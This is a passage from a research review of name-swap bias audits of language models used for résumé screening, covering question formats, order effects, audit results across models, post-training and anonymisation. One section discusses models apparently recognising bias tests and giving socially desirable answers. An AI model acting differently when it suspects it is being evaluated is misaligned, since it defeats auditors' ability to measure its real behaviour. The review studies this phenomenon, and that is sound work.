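The models also used the scale differently. The cut-off that best reproduced a model's yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 but 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. For the latter two, even that cut-off matched only about 80% of decisions. An auditor who collects scores and picks a cut-off afterwards may therefore report a different impact ratio from the one the model's yes-or-no decisions would give.

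A more detailed question format isn't always more accurate. When Roy and colleagues asked whether each qualification was present, the models reliably spotted the added ones, but the rate at which they noticed a missing required one ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The team also tested whether Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes affected scores, and found no significant effect. One résumé scored 55 under one surname and 78 under another, but the researchers picked out such cases afterwards and the differences ran in both directions, so they may be noise.

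A choice between two candidates magnifies small preferences. Suppose one name adds $\delta$ points to a résumé's score, and everything else that separates two similar applications follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. The model then picks the favoured name with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{s}\right)$$

If a name is worth 1 point and $s$ is 10, the favoured name wins 54% of the time. If the applications are so alike that $s$ is 1, it wins 84% of the time. A choice between near-identical résumés can therefore reveal a preference that barely shows in scores, but it overstates how often that preference would decide between ordinary applicants.

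Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, tested 22 models. When the models scored each CV alone, the applicant's sex made a negligible difference (0.09 standard deviations), but when they chose between a man and a woman, they picked the woman in 56.9% of pairs. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, likewise found that discrete choices tend to show more gender bias than the probabilities behind a model's answers.

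### When the model may not declare a tie

A model forced to choose between two equally qualified candidates must pick one even when it has no good reason to prefer either. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested how much this matters. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and added a section on community activities and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine open-weight models compared pairs of résumés under instructions that forbade ties, allowed them or encouraged them.

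When the models could not declare a tie, they overwhelmingly chose the résumé that came first, and selected minority candidates at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. Once the instructions allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs equal, and the disparity disappeared.

The ratio of 0.39 is not comparable to the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, because only one candidate can win a head-to-head choice, while an employer can advance both in ordinary screening. In a head-to-head choice the two selection rates add up to 100%, so a ratio of 0.39 means that minority candidates won about 28% of the time. Even a split of 44% to 56% gives a ratio below 0.8.

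Chen and Xiao call the ratio spurious and attribute it to the candidates' order and the models' preference for fuller résumés. Order alone cannot explain it if each group came first equally often. The preference for fuller résumés does not fully explain it either, because it was similar across groups. When the models compared the same résumé with and without the extra section, they chose the fuller version 58.8% to 63.4% of the time, depending on the group. The background suggested by the section's text, or the particular activities it described, may have influenced the direct comparisons. A weak preference that disappears when ties are allowed would still matter to an employer whose software has to pick one of two finalists.

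A model can correctly declare ties between equally qualified candidates and still fail to pick the better one when they differ. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* includes pairs of equally qualified software engineers, made by rewording one résumé and adding different demographic cues. Llama 3.3 70B correctly declined to choose in 96% of these pairs, close to GPT-5's 98%. But when one candidate had an extra relevant qualification, Llama picked that candidate only 44% to 50% of the time, and nearly all its mistakes were refusals to choose. Auditors therefore need some unequal pairs to check whether a model declares ties indiscriminately.

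### Which candidate comes first

Rozado had 22 models choose between two CVs about 30,700 times, across 70 professions. They chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. This preference was statistically significant in 21 models, while the other, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, favoured the second candidate. At these rates, an auditor who always listed the white candidate first would have found a gap of 27 percentage points in selection rates and an impact ratio of 0.57, even if names had no effect. Rozado avoided this confound by showing each pair twice with the names swapped, so each sex came first equally often.

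The preference for the first candidate also depends on whether being chosen helps or harms the candidate. In a follow-up with 20 models, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) found that the models chose the first person 57.2% of the time for benefits such as a promotion or a loan. The effect was much weaker or absent when the chosen person would be laid off or evicted.

All four of Roy and colleagues' models favoured the last candidate instead. They chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second; the increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In lists of four, the strongest résumé also did best in last place. Roy and colleagues conclude that Nemotron and DeepSeek chose the weaker résumé more often than the stronger one when the weaker came second, because the stronger one then won less than half the time. This does not follow, because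 their format allowed ties, so the weaker résumé did not necessarily win the rest.

Applicant quality may explain some of the disagreement about direction. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) found that three small models favoured the first of two strong résumés but the second of two weak ones. The quality level at which the preference switched varied by model. The experiments by Rozado and by Roy's team also used different models and prompts, so quality is only one possible reason for their opposite results.

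*Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets order effects as a way for a model to express indifference when it must choose. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, the researchers count the pair as a 50–50 split, which improved their predictions of the model's other choices. Yin and colleagues found that this apparent indifference can hide a preference. They repeated comparisons at temperature 1, which lets a model's answer vary, and in one case a model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other.

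Balancing the order stops position from creating a gap between groups, but strong position effects can still hide one. Suppose two résumés are equally good, first place is worth 2 points and a white name is worth 1 point. The first candidate always wins, so over both orders each name wins half the time and the audit finds no gap. GPT-4o-mini came close to this in Yin and colleagues' experiment, choosing the candidate in its favoured position in 92.8% of pairs with one man and one woman. They had selected résumés that were hard for the models to tell apart, so order would probably matter less among ordinary applicants.

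Yin and colleagues recommend repeating such comparisons at a higher temperature to reveal hidden preferences. This helps an auditor measure a name's effect but doesn't remove the advantage of being listed first. An employer that always lists applicants alphabetically would give some surnames that advantage in every search.

### Opposite results from ratings and rankings

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) argues that differences in format explain why audits disagree about the direction of bias. Lukk gave 14 models requests for charitable aid under different names. When the models rated one request at a time on a five-point scale, Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants scored 0.05 to 0.09 points higher than white claimants. When the models ranked several requests together, the direction clearly reversed only for Asian claimants, who placed 0.067 positions lower than white claimants. Hispanic claimants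 placed 0.044 positions lower, which could be due to chance, and Black claimants did about as well as white claimants.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 profiles for each domain from AgentFairBench and presented them under 40 full names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Five recent models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated single applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked groups of four, with ties allowed. The whole study used 40,726 requests.

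The researchers planned 36 comparisons. In each domain and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white ones, and women's names with men's. None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. The results for Black and white names in hiring were as follows, with positive numbers favouring Black names:

| Format | Difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
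| Yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |
| Ranking of four, with extra data | 0.008 positions | −0.044 to 0.060 |

Black names may still have a small advantage in the ratings. The difference in lending was similar, at 0.045 points, with a margin of error from 0.016 to 0.074. Each margin excludes zero, but with 36 comparisons a few such results are likely by chance. When Vohra and Ravikiran let two models reason before answering, the advantage for Black names in those models' hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

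Vohra and Ravikiran conclude from their equivalence test that any ranking penalty in hiring is at most 0.052 positions, but they calculated that limit by comparing Black names with white ones. Lukk's 0.067 penalty was for Asian claimants, so the test does not rule out a penalty of that size for Asian job applicants.

Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or sex in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance, so the evidence supports an order effect about as large as the largest demographic effect, but not a larger one.

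One of the study's own checks shows how easily an audit can create a false result. Vohra and Ravikiran's schedule had assigned Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 points under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When they reworded the instructions, Black names appeared to do worse than white ones, averaging 3.01 against 3.43 in one version. Once every application had the same mix of names, the new wording had almost no effect.

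Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that names were their only cue, that they had 12 profiles per domain, and that five models cannot represent all models. They used short prompts and turned reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it. When they repeated Lukk's aid experiment, both effects were in the same direction as in his study, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm either.

They also note that they allowed ties, so the reversal might still occur when models must give a strict order. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the applications in a group differed in quality, the models never tied them, so forbidding ties would probably have changed little in those groups. Lukk's ranking penalty for Asian claimants was also larger in groups of requests that differed in quality than in groups of identical requests.

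### Tests that models recognise

A model may recognise a test of bias when it is given four résumés that differ only in the name, because recruiters rarely receive such a set. Lukk found a pattern consistent with this when he asked models to divide $10,000 among several people. When the requests were identical except for names that signalled different races, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. When the requests also described different situations, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

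Lukk suggests that the models recognised the test and gave the socially desirable answer. He also considers that they may have learned to answer this kind of prompt from bias tests in their training data, or may have treated equal needs equally. Part of the larger gap could also be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction. The amounts vary between situations, which can increase such an average even if names have no effect.

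Lukk attributes the equal splits to race and gender mainly because models rarely split the money equally when requests differed only in the cause of the person's need. But the cause of need is a plausible reason to give one person more than another. Vohra and Ravikiran made a better comparison, using four applications that differed only in an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. The models declared a tie every time, just as they did when only the names signalled different races. Equal treatment of otherwise identical résumés is therefore not specific to race.

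The hobby comparison still could not show whether the models were reacting to equal content or to an obvious test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models their earlier requests in a new session and asked what each was for. Some questions offered a list of answers and others left the answer open:

| Applications in the request | Called a bias test, from a list | Called a bias test, in own words |
|---|---|---|
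| Identical, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Varied quality, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Varied quality, names from one group | 74% | 5% |

Listing "bias test" as an option prompted the models to choose it. They chose it for 74% of varied groups in which all the names signalled the same race and sex, so there was no demographic contrast to find. The open question is more informative, although a model could suspect a test without mentioning it. Under both questions, the models recognised otherwise identical applications as a test equally often whether they differed in race or in hobby. Matching the content had made the test obvious, so the researchers could not separate the effect of matching from the effect of recognising the test.

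Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, studied this ability more generally by showing 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use. The models told them apart well above chance (ROC AUC 0.76 to 0.89), and the newest model from each major developer did best. But models that can recognise a test when asked may not change their answers because of it. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* provides more direct evidence of this effect, since prompts that looked more like gender-bias tests changed how often models gave male or female answers.

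### Hiding the comparison among different applicants

Auditors can make a test less obvious by mixing strong and weak applications and rotating the names among them. Vohra and Ravikiran did this in the bundles they used to measure ranking effects. A simplified version needs four bundles:

| Bundle | Strongest | Second | Third | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
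| 2 | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
| 3 | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |
| 4 | Asian | White | Black | Hispanic |

Across the four bundles, each group has every level of quality once. If a model ranks only by quality, every group's average position is 2.5. If it moves the Black candidate in bundle 1 below the weaker Hispanic candidate, the Black average becomes 2.75 and the Hispanic average 2.25. The comparison between groups is visible only when all four bundles are combined. The auditor must also rotate the order in which candidates appear so that no group benefits from being listed first.

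Wide differences in candidate quality make the test less sensitive. If neighbouring candidates are 10 points apart and a name changes a score by 1 point, the name will rarely change the ranking. The auditor should include candidates of similar quality with different work histories or wording. Some bundles should use names from only one group, as Vohra and Ravikiran's did, to show how much the averages vary by chance.

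Sending each application separately also hides the comparison from the model. When asked the open question, none of Vohra and Ravikiran's models described a request with a single application as a bias test. But if an employer's software compares candidates side by side, the auditor also needs the mixed bundles, because separate scores will not show how the software treats candidates when it compares them.

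## What name-swap audits of language models have found

The best-known early audits reported that language models favoured white applicants. Most later audits have found either no racial gap or a small one in favour of Black names, along with a more consistent preference for women. People still cite the older results as descriptions of current models.

### The audits of 2024

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which convert texts into long lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. Wilson and Caliskan added names to 554 résumés from nine occupations. For each of 571 job descriptions, they selected the 10% of résumés from the same occupation whose numbers were closest to the description's. They then tested, for each model and occupation, whether white and Black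 names were equally common among the selected résumés.

The models selected white-named résumés significantly more often in 85.1% of the tests and Black-named résumés in 8.6%. These are shares of tests, so they do not show how much more often the models selected white-named résumés. For accountants, 133 résumés, 99 job descriptions and 80 names make about 1.05 million comparisons. If the test pooled them all, selecting 10.1% of white-named résumés and 9.9% of Black-named ones would have counted as a significant preference. The 85.1% could therefore be consistent with a very small gap in selection rates.

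The result also depended on how common the names were. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of text. When they used equally common names instead, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The first set of names may better represent real applicants, but the reversal suggests that the models responded partly to how common a name was rather than to race.

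Black men's names did worst in the first set of names. White men's names did better than Black men's in all 27 tests, and Black women's names did better than Black men's in 66.7% of them. The difference between white men's and white women's names was not significant in most tests.

Other audits from 2024 tested models that generate text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises two of them. Haozhe An and colleagues had models write hiring emails in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024). The models favoured white over Hispanic applicants, but the pattern changed with the prompt. Nghiem and colleagues used more than 750,000 prompts and found that hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names. Armstrong and colleagues tested GPT models in *The Silicon Ceiling*, which Vohra and Ravikiran list among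 the audits that found penalties for minority applicants.

### Fourteen models on the same job postings

Gao and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between older and newer models, because they tested all fourteen models on the same applications with the same prompt. The 6,006 postings were for entry-level jobs at large American companies. The prompt included the company, job title, location and date, but no job description.

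In the table, positive gaps favour white or male names, and negative gaps favour Black or female names. Gaps in parentheses are not statistically significant. The selection rates come from the racial comparison.

| Model | Released | Selection rate | White minus Black, in points | Men minus women, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
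| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52% | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
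| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | (−0.14) | (0.11) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year before Anthropic released it, so either the date or the model's name is wrong. Either way, the model came out after 2023.

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white names and the only one that favoured men. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names and the other four showed no significant gap. Seven of the nine gaps remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women.

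Most of these gaps would easily satisfy the four-fifths rule. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which selected about 22% of men and 28% of women, an impact ratio of 0.79.

Gao and colleagues report that models favouring Black names also tended to favour women, and suggest that one mechanism may cause both preferences. The evidence for this is weak. Across the thirteen models tested for both, the correlation between the racial and gender gaps is 0.31, but it falls to −0.07 when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest preference for Black names but only a modest one for women, while Claude 3 Haiku had the largest preference for women and no significant racial gap.

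### Does the reversal depend on one old model?

Gao's audit is strong evidence that models differ, because it used the same names, postings and prompt for all of them. It is weaker evidence about differences between generations of models, because GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023 and its preferences may not have been typical of that generation.

GPT-3.5 favoured men in Gao's audit, but other audits found different results. Hoffstedde and colleagues describe JobFair (2024), which tested ten models on real résumés for healthcare, finance and construction jobs and found that GPT-3.5 favoured women in all three industries. GPT-3.5 slightly favoured women and non-white candidates in the Texas teaching applications that Gaebler and colleagues used.

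*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026), which began as a 2024 thesis, also tested older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The researchers gave the models 120 résumés under different names or pronouns. Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men. When asked in a separate prompt what salary to offer, most of the models offered women less, although the gap was under 3 cents per dollar with all industries combined.

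A preference for women therefore existed before the newest models. OpenAI offered several versions of GPT-3.5, so the audits may have tested different ones. They also used different jobs and prompts. The shift that Gao and colleagues found may hold for entry-level jobs at large companies but not for every kind of hiring.

### How consistent are the later results?

Women's names have had an advantage in most recent audits. Rozado found that all 22 models in his forced-choice experiment chose women more often than men. Women also did better in all 70 professions, although the difference for carpenters was not significant. Neither larger models nor those that reason before answering were consistently less biased. In the Japanese audit, women's names scored 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale. The effect was largest for GPT-4o and not significant for Llama 3.3 70B.

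Results for race vary more. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), Jiafu An and colleagues randomly assigned names to résumés and asked OpenAI's GPT to score them from 0 to 100. An expanded 2025 version used roughly 361,000 résumés. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, but Black men scored lower. An audit that reported only average effects for gender and race could miss a penalty that applies mainly to Black men.

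In AgentFairBench, by contrast, white men's names had the lowest average scores in all four significant hiring results, between 1.44 and 2.67 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. In one of them, Anthropic's Sonnet model advanced 50.0% of applications with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, an impact ratio of 0.77. Each group had only 48 decisions (24 profiles, each run twice), so the gap amounts to seven decisions. Morla and colleagues also report a result that narrowly missed significance, in which Black men's names scored lowest, 4.54 points below the highest-scoring group.

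Swapping names has almost no effect on some current models. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) first checked that three models could recognise real differences in candidate quality, then tried to provoke bias with weaker candidates, a more casual prompt and language about cultural fit. The effects of race and gender stayed very small. The five models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested likewise showed no significant racial or gender gap in hiring.

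### Comparing the sizes

A gap in percentage points means something different for a model that selects 91% of applicants than for one that selects 25%. One way to compare them is to assume that each decision depends on a score that follows a bell curve. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the selection rates under two sets of names, the names shift the average score by

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)$$

standard deviations, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a selection rate into a position on the curve. Applying this to employers and models gives the following estimates:

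| Who or what decided | Names favoured | Gap in points | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers in Boston and Chicago, 2001–02 | White | 3.2 | 0.22 |
| 108 large US employers, 2019–21 | White | 2.1 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White | 2.1 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Black | 3.0 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Women's | 5.8 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Small 24B, with Meta's details in the prompt | Black | 11.6 | 0.30 |
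| Five models tested by Vohra and Ravikiran | White, not significant | 0.2 | 0.01 |

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap in points matches the large employers' gap, but its shift is nearly twice as large because the model accepted almost everyone. Its shift toward white names was also larger than Llama-3.1-8B's shift toward Black names, although Llama's gap in points was larger.

For studies that use scores, the gap can be divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In the Japanese audit, the standard deviation between résumés was typically 1.3 to 1.7 points, so the advantage of 0.162 points for women's names is about 0.1 standard deviations. The published effect of 0.22 is larger because Hoffstedde and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of the differences between paired scores. Rozado's figure of 0.09 for CVs scored alone appears to use the same method as the published Japanese figure, which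 would make his effect less than half as large.

Standardised effects can also be misleading. Webster found some above 2.0 standard deviations in free AI services, but warns that a moderate difference in points can produce an effect that large when a service gives nearly the same score every time.

### Names, jobs, prompts and formats

The studies disagree partly because researchers chose names differently. When Wilson and Caliskan matched names on frequency, their main result reversed. But the choice of names cannot explain why GPT-3.5-turbo differed from later models in Gao's audit, which used the same names for every model.

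The job also affects which candidates models choose, but not always in line with stereotypes. The models Rozado tested chose women more often in professions where women are more common (a correlation of 0.48), yet they also favoured women in male-dominated jobs. Rozado cites an earlier audit of ChatGPT by Lippens (2024) in which ethnic discrimination appeared mainly in jobs with good conditions or demanding language requirements. Gao's audit used entry-level postings, so it would probably miss such effects.

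The prompt can affect bias as much as the model does. Adding company details to the prompt greatly widened Mistral Small's racial gap, but *Minimal But Conditional* reports that attempts to provoke bias had little effect. The two studies tested different models and added different text, so it is unclear whether newer models are less sensitive or the second study did not try the wording that would provoke bias.

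Question format probably explains why Rozado's results look so large beside those of other audits, since none of his models showed a significant preference when scoring CVs one at a time. Vohra and Ravikiran note that in a study by Nghiem and colleagues, models favoured some groups when choosing between candidates but recommended lower salaries for the same groups when considering one person at a time. The format could explain this difference, but the models were also answering a different question.

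### Did post-training cause the reversal?

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further on example answers and feedback so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful replies. Gao and colleagues suggest that this second stage, called post-training, caused the reversal. They propose that GPT-3.5-turbo repeated the preference for white applicants found in its training text, that later post-training overcorrected for it, and that better methods then brought models closer to neutrality.

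Their audit did not test this hypothesis. The fourteen models also differ in size, design and training text, and the audit included no base models. The last step of the account fits OpenAI's models, which went from favouring white names to favouring Black names to showing no gap. It fits other developers' models less well, since Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.1, both from 2026, still favoured Black names by more than a point.

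Two other studies tested part of the idea by comparing base models with their post-trained versions. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten such pairs choose between two college graduates for an interview, using the names from the experiment at 108 firms. On average, post-training moved the choices 1.5 points towards Black names and 1.1 points towards women's names.

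Nearly all the racial shift came from two models. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 favoured white names by 7.1 and 6.5 points, and post-training reduced both gaps to a point or less. This supports the idea that post-training can remove a preference for white names, but post-training also removed preferences of 2 to 3 points for Black names in the base versions of Ernie 4.5 and Olmo 3.

Bone and colleagues found a more consistent change for age. Post-training lowered the chances of candidates over 45 relative to those under 35 by an average of 3.6 points, and the change was negative in eight of the ten models. The study signalled age with graduation dates, so an audit that varies only the name would not detect this change.

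*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) also compared ten pairs, but stated each candidate's race, gender and disability status instead of using names. Post-training increased the advantages of women and Black candidates about fivefold. Post-trained models in the full set chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They chose disabled candidates 6% less often.

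Much of the fivefold increase seems to come from models responding more strongly to everything in the application. The base models chose almost at random, and post-training also multiplied the weight of education, experience and skills by between 3.4 and 4.5. Relative to those qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.5.

Wang and colleagues also found that the base models in these pairs slightly favoured Black candidates on average, so post-training had no overall preference for white candidates to reverse. Neither study included GPT-3.5, so neither can show why it differed from its successors in Gao's audit.

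### From models to hiring products

None of these audits observed a deployed hiring product working with its own prompts, applicant data and human reviewers. Wilson and Caliskan wrote in 2024 that outsiders had not audited any AI résumé-screening tool for racial or gender bias, mainly because vendors keep most of these tools closed. Webster tested publicly available services, but they were general chatbots rather than hiring software. Bommasani and colleagues analysed pymetrics records from a real hiring product, but its models never received names.

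A product can change the effect of a name by removing it before the model reads the application, or afterwards by combining the model's score with other information or showing recruiters only the highest-ranked candidates. Showing only the highest-ranked candidates could turn a small effect into a large disparity, because a stricter cut-off lowers the impact ratio. If a name lowers every score by 0.1 standard deviations, the ratio is 0.92 when half of the applicants with the favoured name pass, but 0.76 when only 1% of them do. A recruiter could then widen or narrow that gap when choosing whom to interview.

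## Removing names from applications

An employer can stop a name from affecting a decision by deleting it before anyone reads the application, a practice known as blind or anonymous hiring. A screener who receives the same text for Jamal and Greg cannot treat them differently because of their names. The employer doesn't have to find out whether the screener is biased, or whether the bias concerns race, class or age, because the screener can't infer any of these from a deleted name.

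Removing names from applications helps Black applicants if the screener favours white names, and harms them if the screener favours Black names. If the screener ignores names, removing them changes nothing, however unequal the selection rates are.

### Trials with human recruiters

For *Going blind to see more clearly* (2017), Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues asked more than 2,100 Australian public servants to shortlist five of 16 fictitious candidates for a management job. They randomly gave each participant one of three sets of CVs. One set had numbers instead of names. The other two had names, with each candidate's gender swapped between them, so Gary Richards in one set was Wendy Richards in the other.

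A CV was 2.9% more likely to make the shortlist with a woman's name than with no name, and 3.2% less likely with a man's name. If these are relative changes, as the wording suggests, each is about one percentage point, because 31% of candidates made the shortlist. Most of the differences for minority candidates could be due to chance. The exception was a CV with a woman's name and a ticked box stating that the candidate was Indigenous, which was 22.2% more likely to make the shortlist than its anonymous version.

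Hiscox and colleagues conclude that anonymity would have reduced the number of women and minority candidates on shortlists. However, the participants knew they were in a study, and no one was hired. Excluding the few who might have guessed the study's purpose did not change the results, but people may choose differently when they have to work with the person they select. An earlier Australian experiment with real entry-level vacancies found discrimination against ethnic minorities, so the result may not apply outside senior government jobs.

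The French public employment service tested anonymous résumés on real vacancies in 2009 and 2010. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluates the trial, and *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, by the research centre J-PAL, describes its design. An agent first selected suitable applicants for each vacancy. The firm then received, at random, either their ordinary résumés or versions without names, addresses, photographs, ages, nationalities and family details.

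The researchers counted applicants as minority candidates if they were born abroad, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood. Firms interviewed these applicants 2.4 percentage points less often than others when résumés were ordinary, and 13 points less often when they were anonymous. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points.

Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations. The 62% of firms that agreed to take part were already more likely to interview and hire minority candidates than those that declined. The participating firms also gave less weight to gaps in employment when they knew that an applicant belonged to a minority, perhaps because they knew how hard it was for such applicants to find work. Without names and addresses, they could no longer make this allowance. Anonymity therefore made these firms fairer by the name-swap standard but less fair by the standard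 of equal selection rates.

The French government abandoned the policy in 2015. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* notes that a compulsory scheme might have worked differently because it would have included the firms that declined. Evidence from Helsinki, which made hiring anonymous for some job titles but not others, supports this. *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* reports that the change increased the hiring of applicants with foreign names and did not affect wages or how long people stayed in the job. Self-selection also appeared in Helsinki when managers could choose whether to use anonymous hiring. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review of trials in seven countries, concludes that anonymity can make access to jobs more equal but cannot prevent every form of discrimination.

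The same reasoning applies to language models. Most of the later models in the audit by Gao and colleagues slightly favoured Black and women's names, so deleting names would probably lower those groups' selection rates a little.

### What the rest of the résumé reveals

A résumé without a name can still contain many cues to a candidate's ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had a model write one résumé for each of 100 job advertisements in Singapore. They then added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. A Malay candidate might volunteer at a mosque. When the team asked models to identify the candidate's ethnicity and gender, the F1 scores were all above 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

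The list of languages alone was enough to reveal ethnicity, while activities, volunteering and hobbies revealed gender. Tan and colleagues removed the languages last, so they never tested whether the other cues would reveal ethnicity on their own. Their results therefore don't show whether an employer could hide ethnicity by deleting the list of languages.

Chen and Xiao tested this with the résumés from their forced-choice experiment, in which only community activities and interests suggested a background. These cues were plain, moderate or faint, and all 620 versions listed English as the only language. The nine open-weight models read one résumé at a time and either chose one of the five backgrounds or answered that they could not tell.

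The models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They always succeeded with the plainest cues, but their success rate with the faintest ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%, depending on the model. The overall figure depends on how many plain and faint cues the researchers wrote, so it does not estimate how often a model could identify real applicants' backgrounds. The result does show that deleting separate fields is not enough to hide an applicant's background. A program can easily remove a list of languages, but these cues were in ordinary sentences, so an employer would have to cut the whole section to be sure of removing them.

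A language model can also add cues that the applicant never intended. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) took 30 real but anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service and had models write résumés for each one using 40 German and Turkish names. They then deleted the names, replaced many gendered job titles with a common form, and trained a simple program to guess from the remaining words whether each deleted name was a man's or a woman's.

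The program was right 88% of the time for résumés written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 83% for GPT-4o-mini and 67% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 50% for random guessing. The strongest clue was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used a form of "Fachmann", which means much the same. The program could hardly distinguish Turkish from German names.

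Deleting the name afterward did not undo its effect on the wording, because the name was already in the prompt when the model generated the text. Leininger and colleagues suggest that applicants who write résumés with a chatbot leave their names out of the prompt. They did not test whether any screener treats the two kinds of résumé differently.

### Inferring a group and acting on it

A model that can identify an applicant's group when asked may not do so while scoring an application, or may do so without changing the score. Chen and Xiao tested this by giving the models the same résumés with a job description and asking for a suitability score. Any difference between minority and Anglo versions that was shared across the models was below 0.13 points out of 100. Yes-or-no decisions were less informative because most models advanced everyone. The large disparity in forced choices between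 these candidates had also disappeared once the models could declare a tie.

This is good evidence that a model can recognise an applicant's background without acting on it. However, individual models could still have effects in opposite directions that cancel out. The models were also fairly small, with 8 to 36 billion parameters.

Tan and colleagues did find differences in outcomes. Eighteen models scored all 41 versions of the résumé for each job, and the researchers counted how often each group got the top score. The rates for the best and worst groups differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Chinese men usually did best and Malay women worst. When the models compared each version with one without the added section, the groups' win rates differed by a similar amount, 6.5 points, and Indian candidates did worst.

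Some of that gap is probably noise, because it compares the best and worst of eight groups. Counting top scores also magnifies small differences, since a résumé that scores 89 instead of 90 is no longer counted. The models ranked the groups in largely the same order, which is hard to explain by chance. But they all scored résumés with the same 40 added sections, so the similar rankings may reflect the activities in those sections instead of ethnicity. Listing a robotics club, for example, suggests both that the applicant is a man and that he has technical skill.

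Tan's team partly addressed this with résumés that differed only in the language listed. The version associated with Chinese candidates won most often in all four models tested, so hobbies cannot be the whole explanation. Mandarin may still have counted as a useful skill for work in Singapore, even though none of the advertisements required it.

### A college instead of a name

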